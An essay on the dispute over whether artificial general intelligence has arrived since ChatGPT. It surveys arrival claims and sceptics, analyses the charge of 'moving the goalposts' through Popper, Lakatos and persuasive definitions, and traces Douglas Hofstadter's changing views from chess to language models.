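# Have the goalposts for AGI been moved? The dispute since ChatGPT over whether artificial general intelligence has arrived

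## AGI, the claims that it has arrived, and who disputes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. People disagree about how much of each a machine needs to qualify. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a growing number of researchers and executives have said that such machines already exist, and some of them accuse their opponents of changing the standard. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, both of Google, write in Noema's *AI Is Evolving* that AGI "may already be here — we just keep shifting the goalposts." Those opponents reply that the old definitions were too vague for any machine to meet, that failed tests should be replaced, or that the companies selling AI are the ones changing the standard.

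An arrival claim is the statement that some existing system is AGI. In this dispute, a sceptic is anyone who denies an arrival claim, including people who expect AGI within a few years.

### Narrow AI, language models and superintelligence

For decades AI researchers mostly built narrow systems, meaning programs that do one thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, cites MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments; SYSTRAN, which translated text; and IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, adds everyday examples such as reading zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. A narrow system can be better at its task than any person. Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, although it could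 do nothing except play chess.

ChatGPT and its successors are built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical settings adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers train it mainly to predict the next word in a passage of text. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, explains that many researchers think this task is less narrow than chess because predicting text well requires learning grammar and a good deal about the world. A user can then describe a new task in ordinary language, or give a few worked examples, and the model will attempt it without having been trained for it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Much of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is about whether this ability is the generality that the term was meant to describe, or whether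 it covers a wide range of tasks but still lacks something important.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. In *agi (disambiguation)*, which traces the vocabulary, the writer Jasmine Sun cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which such machines "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or something like consciousness. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate.

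Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind based a grading scheme on the same separation in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). One axis divides narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance from "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". Under such a scheme, two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one requires only generality and the other also requires a certain level of performance.

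### Where the word came from

The researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 already wanted machines with the whole range of human intelligence. By the late 1990s, many of their successors had turned to single tasks such as games. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among people who found this frustrating and wanted to return to the original goal. Ben Goertzel, one of those people, told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines at the time, "people thought you were a nutcase."

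The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of new technology, but almost nobody noticed. Hu Zhe's Chinese commentary in Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), describes how the phrase later became a book title. In 2001 a group of researchers planning a book could not agree on what to call it. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" on the group's mailing list because the book was about machines with general abilities. The name also had a pronounceable abbreviation. Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the discussion. The group settled on the name in 2002, and Springer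 published the book some years later.

Around 2005, a stranger joined one of the community's online discussions and said he had used the term in 1997. The others checked and found that he was right. Legg later recalled that their reaction was, roughly, to ask who he was.

(According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term itself dates from the middle of the 20th century. That date fits the Dartmouth ambition, but not the history of the phrase that Hu and Sun give.)

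From there the word spread through workshops, the first in 2006, and through internet forums and futurist mailing lists. In 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky called it "the emerging term of art" for "real" AI, as Sun notes. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." By then AGI was the stated aim of some of the best-funded companies in the world.

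Not everyone welcomed the term. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when it appeared, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those pursuing the real thing and those supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems, some of which later turned out to matter a great deal. Toner remembers the contrast more kindly. In her account, the term distinguished tools like spam filters from something much more capable, which was still so far off that nobody needed to know exactly where it began. The people who adopted the term were naming a direction of research and had not agreed on what would count as achieving AGI, which makes it hard to say now whether anyone has.

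### The arrival claims

The best-known claims since ChatGPT are these:

- **2023:** Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the language models of the day, flaws included, had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI.
- **December 2024:** Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, posted that "we have already achieved AGI", by which he meant a system "better than most humans at most tasks"; the blog post *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) reproduces his words and disputes them.
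- **Late 2025:** Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence.
- **February 2026:** Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, answered their own question with a yes.
- **3 September 2026:** Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported.
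- **6 September 2026:** Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to the same launch by declaring that AGI had arrived, a statement that Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, covered two days later.

Toner points to another serious claim from April 2025, and Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once in March 2026, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Some famous statements fall short of an arrival claim. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 only that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. In September of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that "AGI has been achieved internally" but took it back within hours. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, thought it was perhaps a joke.

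These people make different claims. Kazemi compares a model with most humans across most tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig care mainly about breadth, and acknowledge that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. Chen and his co-authors hold that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Ball measured a model against a definition that a company had published years before. Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Evidence against one claim therefore may not count against another.

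The people who say AGI has arrived also have different interests. Kazemi, Brockman and Huang spoke as employees or heads of companies that gain from the announcement, and Agüera y Arcas works for Google, whereas Chen and his co-authors are university researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. A commercial interest is a good reason to discount an announcement made without an argument, but a much weaker one to discount a published argument, which readers can check.

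### Three groups of sceptics

**Language models lack something essential.** Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within about a week, comparing their essay to the 1960s belief that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. Marcus holds that language models learn to sound human without understanding what they say. He thinks neural networks may be part of an eventual AGI, but that it will also need a way to manipulate symbols, that is, to apply explicit rules to explicit concepts. Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, also disputes the idea that language models alone lead to human-level intelligence.

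Two of the AGI pioneers also have doubts. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and should learn from far less reading than a person does. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel helped to name AGI, so it is a little awkward for the arrival claims that he doesn't recognise it in Astra, the model that prompted two of them. But his impression is one user's report, and a "creative spark" is hard to test for.

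These critics find different things missing. Bach's complaint is about efficiency, which researchers can measure. In a comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous' report on the *Nature* piece, the philosopher Tim Maudlin describes a gigantic look-up table that pairs every possible typed question with a stored answer. The table would give all the right outputs, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that behaviour alone can never settle whether a system is intelligent, and that how it came to produce its answers is relevant evidence.

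**AGI is coming soon but is not here.** Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, is the clearest example of this view. In January 2026 she said Opus 4.5 did not meet OpenAI's definition, because it could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She attributed this to weak on-the-job learning and long-term memory. But she thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to survive and multiply with no humans alive. Most people who say AGI is already here would not accept nearly so dramatic a forecast.

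Her verdict was about one model, and AI has advanced considerably since. But the vending machine example remains more relevant than one might expect. Hu describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Several heads of AI companies have taken the same position. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Todd adds that DeepMind's own levels, even in their 2025 update, put existing systems at "emerging" and not yet at "competent". About a week before Brockman's announcement, Altman was still saying that OpenAI was not quite there, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put progress toward AGI at 80 percent.

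**The concept is unusable.** Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions that looked like a single point from far away. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, a machine would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But it has improved unevenly, so the best systems now satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner would rather people named the specific milestone they have in mind. She neither accepts nor denies that AGI is here, because she doesn't think the question has one answer.

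Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that no single kind of intelligence is good at everything, because cognitive abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility makes them poor long-term planners.

### Why the group matters

To accuse someone of inconsistency, one has to show that they held a standard and later dropped it. If one critic said in 2015 that fluent conversation would prove general intelligence, and another says in 2026 that a machine must learn on the job, they disagree with each other, but neither has changed position. People who complain about "the sceptics" as a single group can easily mistake this kind of disagreement for a change of position.

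The evidence needed to show that someone has moved the goalposts also depends on what that person believes. No exam result can show that Maudlin has, since he thinks no exam was ever enough. One could still object that his condition is hard to check, but that is a different complaint. Cotra is much more open to the charge, because she names things that current systems can't do. If a later model did them all and she still denied that it was AGI, she would need to explain why.

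People who used the term AGI comfortably for years but call it meaningless just as machines get close to it do seem to be avoiding a judgment on whether it has arrived. Toner's answer is that a vague term can be good enough when AGI is far off and useless when it is near. Gopnik doesn't need that answer, because if humans lack general intelligence too, it never mattered how close machines were to it.

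Some people also belong to more than one group. Sun quotes LeCun as saying that "even human intelligence is very specialized", which is much closer to Gopnik's position than to Marcus's. A new LLM that reasoned and planned well would count against LeCun's claims about language models, but not against his remark about human intelligence.

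## What the accusation of moving the goalposts says

In a football match, moving the goalposts would mean changing what counts as a goal after someone has taken a shot. In the dispute over AGI, it means replacing a criterion one had accepted because a machine has met it, with no independent reason for the change. Someone has done this only if four things are true:

1. The person accepted some test as sufficient for AGI, so that a pass would settle the matter.
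2. A system then passed the test as the person had stated it.
3. The person still denies that the system is AGI, and names a new test.
4. Nothing except the result explains the change.

In an invented example, a law professor writes in 2019 that any program able to outscore the average candidate on the bar exam has general intelligence. Four years later, a program does it. The professor moves the goalposts if she then says that the program isn't AGI because it has never won a case in court, and can't explain why court cases matter now when they didn't in 2019.

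Changing one detail of the example can clear her of the charge. If she had written only that a program that fails the bar exam can't be AGI, she would not have said that passing was enough. If she had asked for a program that had never seen the questions, and engineers later found them in its training data, the program would not have passed her test. (If she forgot to mention training data, the program has passed the test as stated, and she has to defend her complaint as a reason for changing the test.) If she says that she was wrong about the exam and no longer knows what would show general intelligence, that is embarrassing, but she hasn't replaced the old goal with a new one. She also hasn't done so if she accepts that the program is AGI and adds that AGI matters less than she had expected.

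She might also learn that the program, despite its score, can't take a simple statement from a client, which almost everyone who passes the exam can do. That would give her a reason to think the exam measures less in a machine than in a person. She could quickly check this reason by asking whether she would have accepted it as grounds for dropping the exam in 2019, before any program had passed.

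People who make the accusation often don't show that anyone accepted the old test. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard writes that "the target we've set for AI intelligence has continually moved," but names nobody who accepted a test and later dropped it. A friend of Béchard's suggests that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike in intelligence. That may well be true, but it is a guess, and someone who was amazed on the first day might have had doubts after a month of use.

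The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In *Moving goal posts*, LaForge (2022) told a mailing list on 1 September 2022 that "the so-called experts" kept moving the goalposts. His example was an expert who held that AGI would never arrive, and that even if it did, it would fall short of "strong AI". That standard is demanding, but LaForge gives no evidence that the expert had ever set a lower one.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

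Sceptics often put their objections in the form "it cannot do X, so it is not AGI". This makes the ability to do X a requirement for AGI, without implying that it is enough. In the same way, an examiner can refuse a driving licence to someone who can't read a number plate without promising one to everyone who can.

The forecast *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* uses tests in this way. It cites ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that people find easy and that frontier models were still failing, and calls them a deliberately low bar. If a model solves the puzzles, the forecast loses an argument, but it doesn't follow that AGI has arrived. Ajeya Cotra's remark that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit uses a test in the same way.

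People easily lose this distinction in conversation. "Wake me when it can run a shop" sounds like a promise to concede, and listeners are entitled to treat it as one. Critics who give only necessary conditions can't be caught moving the goalposts, because they have never said what would be enough for AGI, but that also makes their position somewhat unsatisfying.

### A hundred sceptics who never change their minds

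Imagine five tests of rising difficulty, from holding a conversation (test 1) to running a company for ten years (test 5). Any machine that passes one test can also pass all the easier ones. At the start, 100 sceptics each write down one test as their criterion for AGI, with twenty choosing each test. None of them ever changes their criterion.

When a reporter asks why today's machines aren't AGI, every sceptic cites the easiest test that machines still fail. Even people whose own criterion is test 5 can honestly cite test 1, since a machine that fails test 1 will also fail test 5. Each time a machine passes a test, the twenty people who hold that test as their criterion concede.

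| Tests passed | Sceptics who have conceded | Sceptics left | Test they cite | Average criterion of those left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | none | none |

The reporter hears "the sceptics" name five tests in a row, each harder than the last and just beyond what AI can do at the time. There are 200 occasions (80 + 60 + 40 + 20) when a sceptic responds to a pass by citing a harder test. But nobody has changed their criterion. The average criterion rises from 3 to 5 only because the people with easier criteria have left the group.

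Another 100 sceptics might really move the goalposts. At first, they all say that test 1 would be enough. When a machine passes it, twenty concede and the other eighty say that test 2 is what matters. When a machine passes test 2, another twenty concede and sixty switch to test 3, and so on. At each stage, the reporter hears the same objections from the same number of people as in the first group.

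To tell the steady group from the shifting one, the reporter needs records of individuals. Each person's record must include a dated statement, made before the result, of what would be sufficient and under what conditions, and a later statement showing whether the person conceded and, if not, why not. In the steady group, all eighty people who hold out after test 1 had earlier named a harder test, while in the shifting group all eighty are on record as saying that test 1 would be enough. The records must also include the people who conceded, because quotations collected only from current sceptics would omit everyone who kept their word.

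Few people leave records this good. In *AGI is Here*, Worley (2026) concedes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are a "minimum viable AGI", because they can reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks. He thinks he would "probably" have given these criteria in 2018. He looks like one of the twenty who concede on schedule, but he is recalling his criteria after seeing the new models, and may be recalling ones that the models happen to fit. The same doubt applies to a sceptic who remembers always having asked for more.

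In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus points to a definition he came up with in May 2023 after conversations with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. It describes AGI as flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. This definition is better evidence than a memory because anyone can compare his later statements with it. But it covers only the period since May 2023, and it sets no threshold, so he and his critics could still disagree about whether a machine has met it.

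### Failed predictions

A person can keep the same definition of AGI and still be badly wrong about what machines can do. "These models will never do X" is a prediction, usually based on a theory about how the models work. If they do X, that casts serious doubt on the theory, however one defines AGI.

A few successes can quickly weaken the case for a pessimistic theory. Suppose such a theory gives language models a 10 percent chance of mastering a task within three years, and a rival theory gives them 50 percent. If the models master it in that time, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 50/10 = 5. Three such successes multiply the odds by 125, if the tasks are independent. Someone who initially thought the pessimistic theory ten times as likely as its rival should now think the rival 12.5 times as likely.

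In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that AI would master "image compositionality" within three years. Image generators at the time could not reliably draw, for example, a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) announced that he had won. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus (2025) granted that Alexander had met the specific terms of the bet, but denied that AI had solved the general problem of understanding and building wholes from parts. Marcus was not a party to the bet, so its terms don't show what he would have accepted. Still, the result counts against any theory that implied machines would keep failing such prompts.

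In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic account of how people protect a theory from bad results. He argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out. Einstein's theory of gravitation, for example, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers could have found that they didn't. When a prediction fails, supporters can always add an assumption or reinterpret the theory "ad hoc", that is, only to escape the result. Popper thought that this saves the theory but damages its scientific standing, and that Marx's followers had done it. His remedy was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory, which is why dated statements are valuable in the AGI dispute.

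But Popper was writing about theories, and "AGI must be able to learn on the job" is a definition. It is a decision about how to use a word, so no experiment can refute it. His account works much better for "language models will never learn on the job", which is a prediction.

It may also be too strict, even for predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, came to think that scientists are often right to keep a theory despite failed predictions. For example, Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, published in 1543, implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift a little over the year. Astronomers detected no such shift until 1838, because it was too small for their instruments.

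So he judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories with a shared core. When a prediction fails, supporters keep the core and revise the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if the revisions predict surprising new facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the revisions predict nothing new or the new predictions keep failing.

Suppose a critic's core belief is that language models don't understand anything. The critic also assumes that task X requires understanding, and so predicts that the models will fail at it. If they succeed, at least one of the two beliefs must be wrong, but the critic can keep the core belief and decide that X never required understanding. Doing this once is reasonable, especially if the revised view leads to a new prediction, such as that the same models will fail when the questions are worded in a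 particular unfamiliar way. But if the critic responds to every success only by deciding that the task didn't require understanding after all, the programme is degenerating, even though the critic's definition of AGI hasn't changed.

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 uses Lakatos's distinction to separate fair from unfair changes of test. He or she regards the ARC-AGI series as progressive because each new version sets out beforehand what the next advance would look like. When the third version came out in March 2026, models that could handle the earlier puzzles scored close to zero. Calling the series progressive on these grounds is a little generous, because designers can check that current models fail a test before they publish it, so failure at launch is not a risky prediction. Predicting how long models will keep failing, or what kind of system will succeed, would be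 riskier.

Lakatos also didn't say how many failures should lead people to abandon a programme, and he thought a degenerating one could recover. A critic with a poor record can therefore always ask for more time, but other people don't have to give that critic's next prediction much weight.

### Changed definitions

Lakatos's earlier work, *Proofs and Refutations* (1963), is about definitions and comes closer to the goalposts accusation. It is a classroom dialogue about polyhedra, which are roughly solids with flat faces. The class believes that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

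A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. The sum is now 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this is a "monster" and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and Alpha has described two. Alpha joins two pyramids along one edge, which makes a single surface with a sum of 3. Delta adds the condition that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Alpha asks why Delta doesn't simply define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula works. The teacher later calls Delta's method "monster-barring" and objects that it can get rid of any counterexample.

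A sceptic who says that no machine has general intelligence, and adds a clause to the definition each time a candidate appears, is doing what Delta does. The counterpart of Alpha's joke is to define intelligence as whatever machines can't do yet. Lakatos also supplies a way to catch careless monster-barring. He notes that one real mathematician's definition, designed to exclude a solid with a tunnel through it, also excluded some ordinary solids without tunnels. Similarly, a criterion added to exclude a chatbot, such as original scientific discovery, may also exclude most people.

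The comparison has limits. The teacher never defined "polyhedron" at the start, and remarks that people often propose definitions only when counterexamples turn up, so a late definition isn't proof of bad faith. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) also points out that the polyhedra that obey the formula, those that can be deformed into a sphere, turned out to be a class worth distinguishing. A stricter definition of AGI might likewise mark a real difference between machines and people, even if it was proposed only after a machine had passed the old test. And Delta is protecting a theorem, whereas sceptics like Cotra, who expect extremely capable AI within years, have no such general claim to protect.

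Flew (1975), in *Thinking about Thinking*, describes a simpler version of the same move. A Scottish newspaper reader learns of a crime in England and says that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about a worse crime in Aberdeen, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. Flew thinks he should withdraw his claim or retreat to a weaker one about most Scots. Someone who said that only an intelligent being could write a decent essay, and who now says that the machine's essay shows no "real" intelligence, is in the same position. They could honestly retreat to the claim that most people who write decent essays are intelligent, but we can infer very little about machines from that.

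Flew's story gives readers reason to be wary when a word like "true" or "real" narrows a claim without explaining how, but such a word doesn't always add a new condition. If someone says that no vegetarian eats salmon, and hears about a cousin who eats it and calls himself a vegetarian, it is fair to answer that the cousin isn't really a vegetarian, because the word already excluded people who eat fish. Similarly, the people who adopted the term AGI in the 2000s already wanted "real" AI, as opposed to narrow programs, so a sceptic who uses the word "real" today isn't necessarily inventing a new requirement.

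The American philosopher Charles Stevenson's idea of persuasive definitions, which he described in 1938, helps to explain why people fight over the word. A persuasive definition changes what a familiar word refers to while keeping the feelings attached to it. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example. One person says that a mutual friend lacks culture because he has little education and few literary references. Another keeps the praise in the word "culture" but changes its meaning, replying that the friend's imagination and sensitivity give him a deeper culture than many educated people have.

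"AGI" also stirs strong feelings such as excitement and fear, and it carries prestige. Worley told his readers he hoped the label would wake people up to the risks. Whoever decides what the word covers can change how people react to a machine without telling them anything new about it. Both sides can do this. ICAR objects that Stevenson accuses only the friend's defender, although the person who insisted on literary education also used a definition that suited his purpose.

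A persuasive definition also requires no earlier promise and no passed test. Someone can offer one the first time they discuss AGI, so it is not in itself a case of moving the goalposts. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, warns that the charge of using one is much easier to make than to rebut. Aberdein suggests that, to defend themselves fairly, people who redefine a word should be open about the theory behind the new meaning and explain why it deserves the old word instead of a new one. When the followers of Copernicus redefined "planet" as a body that orbits the sun, critics could complain that they had changed the subject. The Copernicans could answer by pointing at the planets, but nobody can do the same in the AGI dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether any AGI exists yet.

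## Chess, Go and the habit of reclassifying what machines can do

People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts often start with chess. For decades, many people treated the ability to play it as evidence of general intelligence. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Scientific American recalls, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion." AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

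The historian Pamela McCorduck describes an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*. Once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop seeing it as evidence of intelligence and other fields absorb the solution, leaving AI with only the unsolved problems. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the best-known version in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People often credit John McCarthy, who named the field, with the complaint that nobody calls a thing AI once it works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Wired in 2002 that once people understand how a piece of intelligence works, they dismiss it as mere computation.

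Tesler later said that Hofstadter had misquoted him, and that he had actually said *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. The difference matters because people can stop calling software AI without changing their idea of intelligence. Software that recognises printed letters or speech was once a core part of AI, and most engineers now treat it as ordinary software, but someone can make that change without ever having believed that reading an address takes general intelligence. During the "AI winters", when funding dried up, researchers also had a practical reason to avoid the label. Only a change in what counts as intelligence could move the goalposts for AGI.

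McCorduck and Brooks describe people in general, though, and a group can seem to change its mind even when none of its members has. Hofstadter is a better test because he published a view about chess in 1979 and has discussed it ever since.

### Hofstadter's prediction

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter listed ten questions about AI and gave speculative answers, which he said might change as he learned more. One question was whether chess programs would ever be able to beat everyone. He answered no, though he allowed that some programs might beat everyone at chess. He thought these would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs. They would be as temperamental as people, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the task at hand.

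He had reasons for this. In the mid-1970s the best programs played like good amateurs. Melanie Mitchell, once his doctoral student, writes that he was also impressed by the arguments of Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion. Strong human players quickly recognise what kind of position they are looking at, whereas programs searched through huge numbers of possible moves. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the top without the human ability to recognise kinds of positions.

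Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. An earlier version had lost a match to him in February 1996. Soon after that match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's prediction had been thoroughly disproved, because a program that could beat almost anyone at chess had no general intelligence. It couldn't answer simple questions about the game, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point about abstraction, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov's defeat in 1997 removed that evidence, but Davis had already written that the point would survive a human loss.

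Hofstadter's most famous reaction also dates from the 1996 match, although people often attach it to the 1997 defeat. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature, but he now ranked it below them because, in his view, they needed a soul.

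I should look at what he gave up before counting this as moving the goalposts, though it sounds like a textbook case of the AI effect.

 Three statements can't all be true:

- Any program that can beat the world champion has general intelligence.
- Deep Blue can beat the world champion.
- Deep Blue doesn't have general intelligence.

After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost nobody could deny that a machine could play chess at the highest level, or that this machine lacked general intelligence. People therefore had to give up the claim that such play required general intelligence. Hofstadter had also written in 1979 that a generally intelligent program would do other things, such as tire of chess and change the subject, and Deep Blue could do none of them. He was wrong about chess but didn't have to change his idea of general intelligence.

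Music wasn't a new goal either, since it was on the same 1979 list. He wrote then that the idea that a cheap machine might soon compose like Chopin or Bach was a "shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit." *Sounds Like Bach* describes how that belief came under pressure too. In spring 1995 he found a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, and went straight to his piano to play it. He later had a pianist perform an EMI mazurka and a real one at the Eastman School of Music, where many of the faculty thought the program's piece was the Chopin.

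He could have announced that composing had never needed a soul. Instead he told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that EMI had terrified him, and admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. (Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who later declared that AGI was here, had organised the meeting.)

Hofstadter could also be dismissive, saying in the 2013 profile *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that the machine did nothing to help explain how Kasparov sees a chessboard. Hofstadter had gone into AI to find out how minds work, so a win alone would not impress him.

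### Hofstadter on language models

Before ChatGPT, Hofstadter argued that the earlier model GPT-3 had no concepts behind its answers. In 2023 he publicly changed his mind. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of the game designer Amy Jo Kim's podcast, he told her that people who call a chatbot's output inherently meaningless hold "a misleading and misled opinion". He had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently and consistently. He said language models now did this "a great deal", so he felt he had to grant them meaning, and therefore ideas, some thinking and some degree of consciousness.

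He didn't think that they had overtaken people. ChatGPT had recently given him a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails at *n* = 1. But he thought they might very soon be far more intelligent than people, and he hated the idea. He told Kim that the defeats at chess and Go had helped to overturn his most basic beliefs.

In his essay in The Atlantic that July, Hofstadter sounded like a firm sceptic. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. A reader had sent him a GPT-4 text that explained, in his voice, why he had written his book. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called the idea that machines could validly replace human authors an illusion. The essay and the podcast are compatible, since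 a machine might have some thoughts and still be a bad substitute for him.

In June 2025 Hofstadter said he was still "very frightened", in an interview with Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*. In about 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033. His record is close to the opposite of moving the goalposts, because over three decades he repeatedly raised his estimate of what machines could do, and he applied his old account of meaning even though he disliked the result.

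### Other reactions to Deep Blue

The week Deep Blue won, Saletan (1997) listed twenty reactions for the online magazine Slate. Some commentators now wanted a machine to have emotion, self-consciousness or the ability to walk away from the game. Others now said that chess, with its 64 squares and single goal, is a poor test of intelligence. Saletan mocked them, asking, "Why did we think chess was the ultimate test of mental sophistication?" The computer designer Danny Hillis was unusually frank, saying it was time "to move our sense of self-worth to a higher perch."

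Some of these people may well have moved the goalposts, but the list doesn't include what they thought before the match. Where earlier statements exist, they often match the later ones. The Economist's *Fool's mate* (1997), dated eight days before the final game, mocked the idea that beating Kasparov would be a leap forward for AI. The philosopher John Searle had compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator in 1996. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. He was off by thirty years but kept the same standard, saying in 1996, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking."

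Even IBM played down Deep Blue. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* reproduces promotional text in which the company called the machine "less 'intelligent' than the stupidest person." The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, suspected that IBM didn't want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

### Did chess ever need general intelligence?

A rival reading of this history is that people had been wrong to treat chess as a test of intelligence, and they corrected the mistake by dropping it. In *How Hard Is Chess*, the computer scientist David Gelernter compared chess to arithmetic. People can't add without using their minds, but when a calculator adds, we conclude that "arithmetic can be done without a mind." He drew the same conclusion about chess from Deep Blue.

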